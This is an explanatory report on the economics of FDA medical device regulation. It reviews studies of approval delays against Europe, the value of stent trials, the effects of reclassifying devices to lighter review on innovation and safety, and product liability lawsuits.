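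FDA answered the critics in 2012 with a list of 12 devices that Europe had approved and that later turned out to harm patients. They included breast implants and stents for repairing aneurysms, according to TechNewsLit. FDA chose devices that had gone wrong, so the list does not show how common such cases were. Hwang and colleagues found 103 devices without American authorisation in just three fields of medicine, so the 12 could be a small share of all the devices available only in Europe.

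FDA also had a reason to publicise these cases. Congress was debating the renewal of FDA's device-review law that year, and companies were complaining about delays. A critic could just as easily have listed devices, such as the SAPIEN valve, that helped Europeans for years before Americans could get them.

### Newer evidence from within the United States

Most newer research compares American devices with each other, which avoids the differences between US and European records. These studies test whether devices with stronger evidence before approval have fewer problems afterwards.

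Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices*, studied 193 devices that the FDA approved through PMA from 2014 to 2023. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that by July 2025, 68 of them (35%) had had a serious recall and 20 (10%) a Class I recall. Half of the recalls came more than 2.6 years after approval, but the main studies behind the approvals had typically followed patients for only six to nine months.

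Trials of this kind are also often too small to catch rare faults. Kramer and colleagues report that the heart-device studies FDA relied on between 2000 and 2007 enrolled an average of 308 patients. A fault that affects one patient in a thousand would appear in only about a quarter of trials that size. Stricter review could therefore do a lot to establish whether a device works and still miss many of the faults that later cause recalls.

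Mooghali and colleagues did find that recall rates varied with trial design. Class I recalls affected 33.3% of devices whose main study had no comparison group, 12.4% of those whose study used a comparison group from another time or place, and 6.3% of those whose study treated a comparison group alongside. This is consistent with better trials screening out bad devices. But the percentages rest on only 20 devices with Class I recalls, and companies may find it hardest to run controlled trials for the devices most likely to go wrong, such as those that keep very sick patients alive. Class I recalls affected 23.3% of life-supporting devices and 4.5% of the rest. Most other features of the devices and their trials had no clear connection with recalls.

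Serious recalls were also more common among devices for which FDA had required a further study after approval than among other devices (40.0% compared with 22.6%). FDA may have been right to doubt these devices, or the studies may have found faults that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. In that second case, a recall is partly a sign that surveillance is working.

RAPS reports an analysis that is more favourable to slow review. It found that among high-risk heart devices that FDA approved from 2000 to 2010, those with longer reviews had fewer adverse event reports in their first four years on sale. FDA would presumably spend longer on riskier devices, which should have produced the opposite pattern, so the result deserves some weight. However, devices that few doctors use also produce few reports, and the devices with longer reviews could have sold more slowly.

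The 2025 research letter *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that recalls of devices containing AI were uncommon, but tended to come soon after clearance and mostly involved products that nobody had validated on patients. The researchers suggest that the FDA require tests on patients before clearance, or issue clearances that expire unless the company produces confirming data. But companies rarely submit clinical data for 510(k) clearance, so unvalidated products would probably make up much of any list of recalls, just as 510(k) devices do. It would be more useful to compare the recall rates of validated and unvalidated products.

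## What did the extra American testing buy?

For coronary stents, the extra American trials seem to have been worth the time and money. They showed doctors which stents worked better, and doctors in both Europe and the United States changed what they used. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) estimated this benefit, which recall counts would miss, from what hospitals bought. Their conclusion contradicts an older, well-known conclusion about drugs that rests on a different view of how doctors learn.

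### Peltzman's case against proof of effectiveness

In 1962, Congress required drug companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and removed the time limit on the FDA's decision. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, asked whether patients had gained from these changes. Companies introduced about 41 new chemical entities (drugs with a single formula that nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

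Peltzman fitted a statistical model to the years before the law, predicting the number of new drugs mainly from the size of the drug market. The model projected that new drugs would keep arriving at about 41 a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall in new drugs to the law. He also found that slightly more new drugs reached the American market than the British one in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71.

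Fewer new drugs would still be a gain if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors fooled by companies' claims would learn from experience and prescribe the drugs less. But new drugs from 1960–62 held 8.3% of their markets both one year and four years after launch. From prices and sales, he estimated that patients wasted only $0.4 million on ineffective drugs in the first year after a typical year's launches, and that all of that year's new drugs together were worth $43 million more to patients than they cost. Overall, he estimated that the law hurt patients about as much as a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

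This argument assumes that doctors can tell from use whether a drug works. Many patients get better or worse for reasons unrelated to the drug, so a doctor could prescribe a useless drug for years without noticing. Its sales would then be as steady as those of a drug that worked.

Peltzman had some evidence that doctors did learn. He used American Medical Association evaluations to class 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as possibly ineffective, or no better than a cheaper alternative. Those 16 lost about 13% of their market share each year. However, he put only 9 of 94 later drugs in the same categories, so the law may have screened out more bad drugs than his sales figures showed. He thought the money wasted on such drugs had fallen only in proportion to the number of new drugs. He also left unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs out of the calculation, although the birth defects caused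 by the drug thalidomide had led to the law's passage.

### What doctors did when trial results came in

A coronary stent is a small mesh tube that holds open a narrowed artery supplying the heart. In the United States it is a Class III device, so a new one needs PMA and normally a randomised trial. Grennan and Town used a market-research firm's monthly records from 2004 to 2013 of which stents hospitals used and what they paid. The records covered 372 American hospitals and 416 in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain.

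European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe 10 months earlier on average, or 17 months earlier if they were coated with a drug that limits scar tissue. These gaps are much shorter than the three years typical of PMA devices, probably because these stents were newer versions of a familiar product. Of the stents sold in Europe, 81% never reached the United States, but they still made up 23% of the stents that European hospitals used.

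Stents approved in the US came with more evidence. Grennan and Town found published trials for 85% of FDA-approved stents and 20% of stents sold only in Europe, though their table seems to give the 20% for all stents at the time they entered Europe. For stents with published trials, those trials typically included a total of 1,313 patients before American approval and 280 before European approval. American trials took nine months longer, mostly because of the time needed to recruit the extra patients.

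Companies were already selling these stents in Europe while testing them for the FDA, so European doctors could follow the results as they came in. Grennan and Town therefore compared the use in Europe of stents that were in American trials with the use of stents that were not. If doctors learn from the trials, their use of the stents being tested should become steadier as they settle on an opinion, and should also rise on average if they dislike uncertainty.

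Over two years on the European market, use of the typical stent in an American trial rose about 2.7-fold, relative to the number of patients who were examined but didn't get a stent. Volatility, measured by how much each stent's use varied around its own average, fell by more than half. For stents outside American trials, use rose about 1.5-fold from a very low level, and volatility fell by only about 15%. The two groups started out about equally volatile, so there was probably as much to learn about one group as the other.

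Grennan and Town describe use of the stents outside trials as flat, which slightly overstates the contrast. Both differences between the groups are in the expected direction, but neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The case of CoStar makes the explanation easier to believe. Johnson & Johnson acquired this new type of stent after promising small studies but before the large trial for the FDA. That trial found CoStar less effective than existing stents, and its share of the European market fell sharply. European doctors had already been using CoStar, but apparently they learned how it compared with other stents only from the American trial.

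Grennan and Town also tested other explanations. One was that companies might have promoted a stent harder if they planned to sell it in America. Use of the same stents stayed level after their American launch, which is hard to reconcile with a slow build-up from marketing. As a placebo test, Grennan and Town looked at the balloons that doctors use to widen arteries. These are Class II devices and face similar requirements in the United States and Europe, so American trials should not have made a difference. Balloon use showed no sign of learning.

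Use of the more popular and the less popular stents moved towards the middle by about the same amount, as one would expect if doctors were responding to both good and bad news. If doctors had taken the trial itself as a sign of quality, because a company would be unlikely to pay for one if it expected a bad result, they should mainly have revised their low opinions upwards.

When Grennan and Town fitted their full model to the European data, they found clear learning from trials and none from ordinary use. Given the margin of error, there could still have been some learning from use, at up to about a quarter of the rate from trials. A low rate makes sense, since nobody was systematically recording which stent a patient received and how the patient then fared.

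This weakens Peltzman's inference from steady sales that doctors had judged new drugs correctly from the start. Use of the European stents outside trials was also fairly steady, probably because doctors were learning little about them. Drugs may be different, because patients take many of them repeatedly and can stop taking any that don't help, whereas a stent stays in.

### How much testing was worth paying for

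Grennan and Town then modelled the stent market to find out whether the information was worth the delay. In the model, each stent has a true quality that nobody knows, not even its manufacturer. The tests for European approval give everyone a rough estimate of it. Each month of an American-style trial adds another imperfect measurement, and doctors combine the measurements, giving more weight to the more precise ones. They choose the stent with the highest expected quality for the patient, after subtracting for its price and for their uncertainty about its quality.

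Each month of a trial adds the same amount of precision (one divided by the variance of the estimate), so uncertainty falls quickly at first and slowly later. The tests for European approval provided almost as much information as 12 months of an American trial. The table gives Grennan and Town's estimates of what further testing would add if the same stents stayed on the market.

| Testing before sale | Uncertainty about quality (standard deviation) | Examined patients who get a stent | Average shortfall in quality per stent |
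|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 12.5% | $1,096 |
| European requirements | 0.19 | 24.0% | $560 |
| 6 more months | 0.16 | 26.4% | $429 |
| 12 more months | 0.14 | 27.9% | $348 |
| 18 more months | 0.13 | 29.0% | $292 |
| 30 more months | 0.11 | 30.3% | $221 |

The shortfall is the difference between how good doctors expected their chosen stent to be and how good it really was, converted into dollars. A shortfall occurs even when estimates are right on average, because doctors tend to choose the stents they have overestimated. The no-testing row is the least certain, since every stent in the data had passed European tests.

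In the model, each extra month of a trial also keeps a new stent from patients for a month and costs the company $1.6 million. That figure comes from the same industry-backed survey that put FDA-related spending on a PMA device at $75 million, so it may be too high. Some companies would decide that a longer trial wasn't worth the cost. Predicting which ones was too hard, so Grennan and Town calculated two extremes, one in which the cost deters no companies and one in which it deters more than it probably would in reality.

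The answer hardly changed between the two. Total surplus, which is the value to patients plus companies' profits after the cost of testing, peaked when trials were 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required. Europe could have raised its surplus by about 3–7% by requiring more testing. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Town said the research team had expected to find the FDA too demanding and was surprised to find the United States so close to the best policy.

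Grennan and Town conclude that American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best policy in their model. The match is closest for drug-coated stents, which had a 17-month lag. For all stents, the 10-month lag is within the margin of error at one extreme and just below it at the other. If the FDA erred, it more likely required too little testing of stents than too much.

The best length for the extra trial also depended heavily on the product. If the quality of new stents had varied half as much, further testing would have been worth almost nothing. If it had varied twice as much, the best extra trial would have lasted 18 or 19 months, and the gains would have been much larger. If a trial had cost five times as much, further testing would have added nothing to total surplus in the extreme case where costs deter many companies.

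The best trial length also depends on what treatments already exist. In a version of the model where doctors had no stents when the new rules began, the best length for the extra trial fell to 7 or 8 months, because patients had no stent at all while they waited for a new one. The inoperable patients waiting for the SAPIEN valve were in a similar position, since their alternatives were poor. The first version of a device may therefore need a shorter trial than later versions.

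### Learning after the sale

Grennan and Town found the largest gain from a policy that nobody had yet tried. If doctors learned as much from a month of ordinary use as from a month of trial, at no extra cost, the best policy would add no premarket trials to Europe's requirements. Total surplus would then be 15–18% higher than under the best policy based on premarket trials alone, because patients would get new stents sooner and doctors would still learn which were better.

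A 2015 draft of *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* estimated this gain at 24% and Europe's gain from more premarket testing at 20%. The published figures are lower, especially for Europe, and should replace the draft's.

Grennan and Town present the 15–18% figure as an extreme case. Doctors may give one type of stent to sicker patients, so simply comparing results from ordinary use can mislead. But ordinary use involves far more patients and might expose rare problems that a trial would miss. If learning from use were slower than learning from trials, some extra testing before sale would still be worthwhile.

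Regulators also could not safely rely on better surveillance until it existed. FDA's network for searching hospital and insurance records took eight years to start monitoring its first two devices. If FDA had shortened trials in 2016 because it expected the network to replace the lost evidence, doctors would have had less evidence for those eight years.

### Europe's free information

Europe got part of the benefit of American testing without requiring any of it. Grennan and Town estimate that European surplus would have fallen by 6.4% if the United States had required no more testing than Europe did and Europe had kept its own rules. European doctors would still have had early access to new stents, but fewer test results to help them choose.

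Europe's lighter rules look more sensible given the information that American trials provide. Counting that information, Grennan and Town estimated that the best extra European trial would last only 6 to 13 months and raise total surplus by 1.0–2.7%. At the low end, they could not rule out a gain of zero.

But Europe could rely on evidence from trials elsewhere only while another large market required them. A company that would not run a large trial to sell in Europe might run one to sell in America, where prices were higher. If American regulators had copied Europe because it seemed to be doing well with less testing, both would have lost the information from those trials. *Pharmaceutical Regulation and Incentives for Innovation in an International Perspective* (Dubois, 2025) describes a similar problem in paying for drug research, where countries can free-ride on what others spend.

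Two or three years of ordinary use in Europe seem to have taught American doctors little about which stents worked better. That is some evidence against the idea that late approval protects Americans because Europeans discover the problems first. European use could still have exposed a stent that broke or caused sudden harm, since a rare fault may lead to a recall without changing the usage figures much.

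### A simple formula for the length of a test

A much simpler calculation than Grennan and Town's shows why the best amount of testing can be long for one product and zero for another. Suppose a product may have a harmful defect, and testing gradually finds such defects. The terms are:

- T, the length of the test in months
- b, the benefit that people miss for each month they wait
- c, the cost of each month of testing
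- H, the harm done if a defective product goes on sale
- p0, the chance of a harmful defect before testing starts
- k, the speed at which testing finds defects

The chance that a defect is present and survives T months of testing is p0·exp(−kT), which falls by the same proportion every month. The expected total cost is therefore:

(b + c)·T + H·p0·exp(−kT)

The cost of waiting and testing rises steadily with T, while the expected harm falls quickly at first and then more slowly. One more month is worthwhile as long as it prevents more expected harm than it costs. Expected harm falls at a rate of k·p0·H·exp(−kT) per month, so the best moment to stop is when:

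k·p0·H·exp(−kT) = b + c

Dividing both sides by k·p0·H and taking logarithms gives the best length:

T* = (1/k)·ln(k·p0·H/(b + c))

This length minimizes the total cost because each further month of testing prevents less harm than the one before. If k·p0·H is smaller than b + c, testing raises the total cost from the start. The formula then gives a negative number, and the best length is zero.

As an invented example, suppose p0 is 0.1, k is 0.15, H is $2 billion and b + c is $10 million. That value of k means each month of testing finds about 14% of the remaining defects. Then k·p0·H is $30 million, three times b + c, so T* is ln(3)/0.15, or about 7.3 months.

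With no testing, the expected harm would be $200 million. After 7.3 months of testing, it falls to about $67 million, and waiting and testing have cost $73 million, for a total of $140 million. After 24 months, the expected harm is about $5 million, but harm and costs together total $245 million, which is worse than not testing at all.

The length of the best test grows only with the logarithm of the harm, H, so each doubling of H adds 4.6 months. Halving H, for instance by catching defective devices soon after sale and stopping their use, shortens the best test from 7.3 months to 2.7. This is a simple version of Grennan and Town's finding that better learning after sale can replace some testing before it.

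In the example, the best length of testing is longest when tests find defects at a moderate speed. If they found defects five times as fast, the best length would fall to 3.6 months, because there would soon be little left to find. If they found defects a fifth as fast, it would fall to zero, because a month of testing would achieve too little to justify the wait. Grennan and Town found the same pattern for stents. The best extra trial was 0 or 1 month with trials a fifth as precise, and 9 to 12 months with trials five times as precise.

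The formula counts only harmful defects, but stent trials were valuable mainly because they showed which stents worked better. It also assumes that defects found in testing do no harm, although patients in a trial can be hurt too. Finally, waiting may do harm beyond the benefit missed. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, points out that people waiting for an approved treatment may turn to unsafe or ineffective ones outside FDA's control, which would make b larger and the best test shorter.

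### How good was the American evidence?

Stents probably had better trials than most heart devices. In *Strength of study evidence examined by the FDA in premarket approval*, Dhruva, Bero and Redberg (2009) found that only 27% of the 123 studies behind heart-device PMAs from 2000 to 2007 were randomised. Only 14% were blinded, meaning that patients or researchers didn't know who had received which treatment. Of the 78 approvals, 65% relied on one study each.

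The studies also rarely measured directly what patients care about. Of their 213 main measures of success, or endpoints, 88% were surrogates, which stand in for outcomes such as living longer. For a stent, a typical surrogate is whether doctors had to treat the same spot in the artery again. Avoiding another procedure matters to patients, but it doesn't mean they avoided a heart attack. For a wire that connects a device to the heart, the surrogate might just be whether the doctor managed to implant it.

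Only about half of the endpoints were compared with a control group, and for nearly a third of those, researchers had chosen the control group in retrospect. For 78% of the 157 endpoints that Dhruva and colleagues could check, the number of patients enrolled did not match the number analysed, which can bias a result if the missing patients did worse than the rest.

Kramer and colleagues also review a related analysis of "training patients", the first patients on whom a doctor tries a new device. Twenty of the 123 studies enrolled such patients, and all 20 excluded them from their effectiveness calculations. The published results may therefore describe how a device performs when the doctor has practised with it, while in ordinary practice many patients are treated by a doctor using it for the first time.

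Some of these weaknesses are hard to avoid. For example, a surgeon cannot easily hide from patients whether they have received a heart pump. Kramer and colleagues also cite a more favourable review of PMA studies from the same years. In that review, 82% of effectiveness endpoints had clear definitions and a set time for measurement, though a clearly defined endpoint can still be the wrong one.

These findings limit how far Grennan and Town's result extends to other heart devices. FDA-approved stents were typically tested on 1,313 patients across two trials, while the studies that Dhruva and colleagues reviewed averaged 308 patients each. In Grennan and Town's model, halving the precision of trials cut the gain in total surplus from 4–6% to 1–2%, and at a fifth of the precision the gain disappeared. So a company could spend a year on a weak trial that delays its device and teaches doctors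 little. For such devices, better-designed trials might do more good than longer ones.

### Where the stent results apply

Grennan and Town studied one product over ten years, and their calculations show that the result could easily change for a product with different costs, quality or alternatives. They warn against applying the 16 to 17 months to other devices without similar estimates for them. The average quality of new stents stayed flat over the period, so patients gained mainly from having more choice. They would have lost more by waiting if each new stent had been much better than the last.

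The buyers were also unusually well informed. Cardiologists who implant stents are a small group who follow trial results closely and discuss them at several large conferences a year. Grennan and Town assume that once the European tests are done, these cardiologists know as much about a new stent as its manufacturer does. Family doctors or consumers might never hear about a trial result, or might not know how to interpret it. They might benefit more from a regulator that keeps poor products off the market than from one that mainly produces information.

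The measure of benefit also depends on those specialists' judgement. Grennan and Town inferred a stent's quality from how often doctors chose it, rather than from deaths or heart attacks. Doctors tended to favour stents whose patients had needed fewer repeat procedures in trials, which is reassuring. But if doctors cared too much about convenience, or disliked uncertainty more than their patients did, the estimated value of testing would be wrong.

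The study also can't show what basic safety testing is worth. Every stent in the European data had passed a safety check broadly similar to the American one, so the data include no stents sold without any review. The difference was in the evidence of effectiveness. Grennan and Town estimate that about half as many patients would get a stent without even Europe's testing, but this takes the model well outside its data. They consider decisions about whether to have any safety testing at all the furthest from the case they studied.

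Finally, in the model, a longer trial can delay a stent or keep it off the market, but it cannot stop a company from starting work on one. In reality, the cost of the trial might deter a company or its investors from ever starting, and the lost product would not appear in any hospital's records.

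## What does stricter review do to firms' investment?

Companies seem to invest more in a type of medical device after FDA relaxes its review, judging by their patents and by how many new firms enter. The best evidence comes from device types that doctors and patients had used for years and that FDA considered fairly safe for their class. There is less evidence on new kinds of device, but it shows that the first company to seek approval waits longer than those that follow, which gives a company some reason to let a competitor go first.

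### The cost of going first

Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care and the Regulation of Medical Technology*, measured that wait using FDA's records of 847 high-risk devices submitted for PMA between 1977 and 2007. FDA sorts these devices into narrow product codes, such as one for silicone breast implants. The first device in a code took 34% (7.2 months) longer to win approval than the first device submitted in that code after that approval. Among later devices, the order of arrival made no clear difference. Stern's published article, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), gives the same figures.

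For drugs, Stern found the reverse, with each later drug for a given disease taking about 2% longer to be approved than the one before it. A drug company knows roughly what it must submit, because nearly every new drug goes through the same three phases of trials. Devices differ too much to have a similar standard series of trials. Acorn Cardiovascular, which made a device to shrink enlarged hearts, thought it was close to approval in 2002, but FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

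Stern estimated that the 7.2-month delay costs a company more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. She calculated that the average cost of $94 million, invested elsewhere at 11.5% a year, would have earned about $6.7 million during the delay. This slightly overstates the loss because it treats the whole $94 million as already spent when the delay begins, but it also leaves out what the company spends while it waits.

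The $94 million figure, which covers everything from the first concept to approval, comes from a 2010 industry-backed survey by Josh Makower, Aabed Meer and Lyn Denend. The same survey produced the $75 million figure for FDA-related spending. About a fifth of the industry's firms answered, and firms with a grievance against FDA had more reason to do so. Companies might also have run some of the trials anyway, to persuade doctors and insurers. The true cost of FDA's requirements is therefore probably lower than these figures.

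Stern's 7% doesn't depend on the survey, though, because it follows from the interest rate and the length of the delay. If a device really cost $50 million, the loss would be about $3.6 million, which is still 7%.

Her other estimate, that the delay costs a device about 8% of its lifetime revenue, is much less reliable. It is based on Medtronic, the largest device company, which earned 38% of its 2013 revenue from products launched in the previous three years. That figure reflects one company's mix of products in one year. A delay may also postpone sales rather than eliminate them.

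A delay in approval uses up patent life, since a patent's term runs from the day the company applies for it. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of research on Europe's system, describes a 2026 model in which three extra years of protection for European class III devices raised companies' development effort for Europe by about 13%. That figure depends on the model's assumptions.

### Unclear requirements or unfamiliar technology?

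FDA might need longer to understand a technology it has never seen. To test this, Stern looked at 183 heart devices in eight families, such as pacemakers, stents and replacement valves. Each family contains several product codes, because FDA may create a new code when a design changes. The first implantable defibrillator, for example, was entirely new to FDA. A later model with two electrodes in the heart got a new code but worked on a familiar principle. If unfamiliar technology caused the delay, FDA should have taken longer with the original defibrillator than with the later one.

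Stern found that being first in a code added 5 to 7 months, even after she accounted for whether the device was first in its family. Being first in the family added no measurable further time. The Washington Diplomat's *Too Slow or Too Sloppy Medical Devices Want Faster FDA Approval* quotes her conclusion that there was "something more administrative in the delays".

However, the evidence against technology as a cause is weak because it rests on only eight first devices, one from each family. The margin of error runs from about 13 months faster to 9 months slower. A new code may also mark a design change that raises a real safety question, which a careful reviewer would spend longer on.

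Stern has better evidence that unclear requirements slow reviews. Between 2008 and 2010, FDA published guidance on how it would evaluate applications for four groups of heart devices. The average review time for drug-coated stents fell from 15.4 months before the guidance to 8.8 months after it. Review times also fell for ordinary stents, heart valves and a type of catheter. Across all four groups, the drop was about 40%, or 6.1 months.

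Only 15 of the devices came after the guidance, and FDA's staff had gained experience by then. Approval times for the later devices may also look short because slower applications from the same years were still waiting for a decision when Stern collected her data. She ended her main sample in 2007 to avoid that problem.

*Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, from the Smith School of Business, reports that Stern advises FDA to publish guidance promptly. Prompt guidance would be hardest to write for the devices that wait longest. FDA wrote its guidance on drug-coated stents six years after the first application, when it had already cleared four of them, so the guidance could help only later companies. To help the first company, FDA would have to decide how to judge a kind of product before it had reviewed one.

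The first company therefore pays to work out with FDA what evidence is needed, and its competitors learn the answer for free. Votes on FDA's advisory panels suggest that competitors do benefit. In another chapter of her dissertation, Stern found that panel members with financial conflicts of interest were 18% more likely than others to vote for a new device, mainly because they favoured products that competed with those of the companies they had ties to. This would make sense if one approval makes the next one easier to get.

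Companies short of money were also less likely to be the first to enter a device code. Depending on the definition, their share of first entrants into heart-device codes was 25% to 52% lower than their share of later entrants. Long waits could explain this, since small companies find it harder to raise the money to cover them. But small companies may also lack the research budget to invent a new kind of device, and Stern could not observe what they would have done with a shorter wait.

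BCG argues that the approval gap also changes what companies invent, because it rewards devices designed for European patients over those designed for specifically American needs. BCG bases this claim on an analysis of the economics of device development, not on a count of inventions.

### When FDA moved devices to a lower class

Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, measured invention and entry directly by studying what happened when FDA moved whole types of device to a lower class with looser rules. He studied 12 types that went from Class III to Class II on FDA's own initiative, including soft contact lenses for daily wear, digital mammography machines and spinal fusion implants. These could then use 510(k) instead of PMA. He also studied types such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing, which FDA moved from Class II to Class I in 1996 and 1998, so their makers no longer needed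 clearance.

For each type, Rogers compared the change after the move with the change over the same years in types that had not moved. This removes trends that affected both, such as a general rise in patenting. He used three comparison groups:

- types with similar numbers of patents, submissions or adverse events beforehand, which he prefers
- types used for similar conditions, such as extended-wear contact lenses, which stayed in Class III
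- types that FDA moved only years later

The method works only if the device types would have followed similar paths without the move. They had followed similar paths before the moves, and companies could rarely predict when FDA would act. The decision on contact lenses, for example, took about ten years. Rogers left out moves from Class III to Class II that companies had requested, because patents on those devices jumped in the year of the announcement.

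The table shows his estimates per device type per year, from the December 2025 version of the study, using his preferred comparison group. "Unclear" means the change is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| | Class III to II: average before | Class III to II: change | Class II to I: average before | Class II to I: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 8.3 | +11.6 | 16.5 | +10.4 (unclear) |
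| New devices submitted to FDA | 0.95 | +3.0 | – | – |
| Firms submitting their first device | 0.07 | +0.42 | – | – |
| New firms filing patents | 3.9 | +6.4 | 7.5 | +5.4 |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 | +3.0 | 0.14 | −1.8 |
| Reported deaths | 0.08 | +0.9 (unclear) | 0.21 | −0.4 (unclear) |

After device types moved from Class III to Class II, patents rose by about 140% and submissions by about 315%. Entry by new firms rose by 600%, but only from about one firm every 14 years to one every two years for a typical device type. The least experienced firms increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced. This difference fits Stern's finding that uncertainty about the FDA's requirements is a burden on firms.

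Some of the new submissions were for existing inventions. Submissions jumped at once, probably because companies had products ready that had not been worth taking through a PMA, including some already on sale in Europe. Patents rose gradually, as one would expect if companies had started new research. The later patents were also cited more often and were worth about twice as much, judging by how companies' share prices reacted to them. Rogers credits the contact lens decision with helping to produce a patent worth $930 million.

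Companies might have moved research money from other devices instead of spending more in total. Rogers found no statistically significant drop in patents for closely related device types, but he could not rule out that companies took the money from unrelated ones.

Moving devices from Class II to Class I had less effect on invention. The number of new firms filing patents rose by 72%, but the increase in patents overall was unclear.

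Rogers's estimates also imply that the prices of procedures using these devices fell by about 27%. He reports the fall as 32%, but his estimate is −0.32 in logarithms, which corresponds to 27%. It comes from only 15 device types, ten of them for blood tests, and just two years of prices from before the change. When he used links between devices and procedures made by professional medical coders instead of an AI model, the fall was about 13%. More competition probably lowered prices, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

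### Did the devices become less safe?

Rogers concludes that moving devices from Class III to Class II did not consistently change the number of serious adverse events. However, he estimates that reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year for each device type. The rise was statistically significant in his preferred comparison, and the other two comparison groups gave almost the same increase, though with wider margins of error.

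The rise may only mean that doctors used more of these devices. Rogers could link only three of the 12 device types to insurance claims, too few to adjust for use, so the effect on risk per patient is unknown.

Rogers estimates that these moves did more good than harm, even counting the extra deaths. He values the harm at about $11 million a year for each device type and the new inventions at $32 million. But his calculation leaves out what clinical trials teach doctors about effectiveness, which was the main benefit Grennan and Town found for stents, so it is a poor basis on its own for deciding whether to drop a trial.

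Rogers found that safety improved for devices that moved from Class II to Class I. He estimates that reported hospitalisations were 61–71% lower than they would otherwise have been.

Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a set of slides about an earlier version of the study, raised a problem with this result. Before the change, each device type averaged 0.14 reported hospitalisations a year, and Rogers estimates that the change lowered this by 1.8. Because a count cannot fall below zero, reports about the comparison devices must have risen sharply while reports about the reclassified devices did not.

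Fiedler, a health economist at the Brookings Institution, pointed to a likely reason. FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, the same year FDA first moved a large group of device types to Class I. Before then, the database recorded so few events that two device types could look equally safe when they were not. FDA had chosen the reclassified types partly for their good safety records, using more information than the database contained. Once manufacturers' reports were included, these safer types would have shown fewer events than others even if FDA had not reclassified them.

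In the December 2025 version, Rogers answers this in several ways. Most directly, he looks only at reports from people other than manufacturers, which the database had covered for longer, and finds that serious events fell in these too. The improvement also remained after he adjusted for how often doctors used the 15 device types he could link to procedures.

He then looked at recalls, which do not depend on the adverse event database. Recalls of the two groups were similar until about seven years after the change, when recalls of the reclassified devices fell to about half the level of the others. If FDA had merely picked safer devices, the gap should have been there from the start. But recall records began only in 2000, so he could not compare recalls before and after the change, and something else could have caused a drop that came seven years later. The recall data weaken Fiedler's objection,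 but the size of the improvement is still doubtful.

Fiedler also argued that the Class III results would not apply to most other Class III devices, because FDA had chosen unusual ones to move. Better data cannot fix this, and Rogers accepts that his estimates describe the lower-risk devices in each class. None of the devices he studied sustains life, so we can learn little from his findings on contact lenses about what would happen if FDA stopped requiring trials for heart valves.

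### Lawsuits in place of review

Rogers thinks safety improved in Class I because companies had more to fear from lawsuits. In the United States, an injured patient can sue a manufacturer under state law, but approval by a federal agency can block the claim. In the early 1990s, courts often blocked claims over devices with 510(k) clearance. Makers of Class I devices had no clearance to use as a defense, so they had to prevent injuries or pay for them.

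The difference between large and small firms fits this explanation. After the change, large firms became more than 150% more likely to file at least one patent that mentioned safety, while small firms responded less. Large firms can lose a great deal in court, but the threat of a lawsuit gives small firms less reason to be careful because they can go bankrupt and leave most of the damages unpaid.

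The timing fits the lawsuit explanation less well. In 1996, the Supreme Court weakened Class II devices' protection from lawsuits in general. Devices that stayed in Class II therefore became easier to sue over at about the same time as those that moved to Class I, which makes it harder to attribute the difference between the two groups to lawsuits.

In 2015, FDA removed the clearance requirement from more than 200 further device types, most of which already had no protection from lawsuits. Rogers found no significant change in their serious adverse events or recalls, which he takes as a sign that lawsuits had driven the earlier improvement. This result is also the cleanest evidence that removing review from low-risk devices did no visible harm, since the reporting changes of the 1990s could not have affected it. The number of new firms filing patents each year rose by about five per device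 type, from an average of 12.

Lawsuits can also discourage new products. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a large group of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to submit a new device of the same kind to the FDA. Its competitors also submitted fewer, but the drop was smaller. One possible reason is that lawyers advise against redesigning a product during a case, because the change may look like an admission that the original was defective.

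But the damage was limited. Submissions for other kinds of device did not fall, companies kept filing patents, and new products recovered soon after the lawsuits ended. Devices launched during or after the lawsuits were also less often linked to deaths and injuries.

In an earlier study, Galasso and Luo found a case where the damage spread much further. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material used in the implants. Large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and innovation in many of those implants fell sharply. The suppliers earned little from this market compared with what a lawsuit could cost them.

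Lawsuits can replace review only if patients can find out what harmed them. For two decades the FDA kept reports on about 100 kinds of device in a separate system that the public could not search. Galasso and Luo found that whether the reports were public significantly affected how likely companies were to be sued. The responsible company must also be able to pay. This is a problem for Rogers's argument, because lawsuits do least to restrain the small, inexperienced firms that gain most from lighter review. He suggests requiring these firms to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would have a reason to check their safety.

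For the riskiest devices, American law partly makes companies choose between strict review and the risk of lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that premarket approval (PMA) blocks many state-law claims, and the number of lawsuits over PMA devices then fell. Some of what a company spends on PMA therefore buys protection from lawsuits.

That bargain is harder to defend when the review is lighter. *Breakthrough or Breakaway Innovation?* (Johnson, 2026) examines devices from FDA's breakthrough programme, which is meant to bring promising products to patients sooner. Some of these devices have already harmed patients, who will probably have few legal remedies against the makers. Johnson argues for allowing more lawsuits over such devices and for closer FDA supervision during and after the programme.

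### Lighter rules for older devices

Rogers's second explanation is that a device type becomes safer to deregulate as people learn how it fails. Once the common faults are known, the FDA can write standards that address them and no longer needs to fully review each product.

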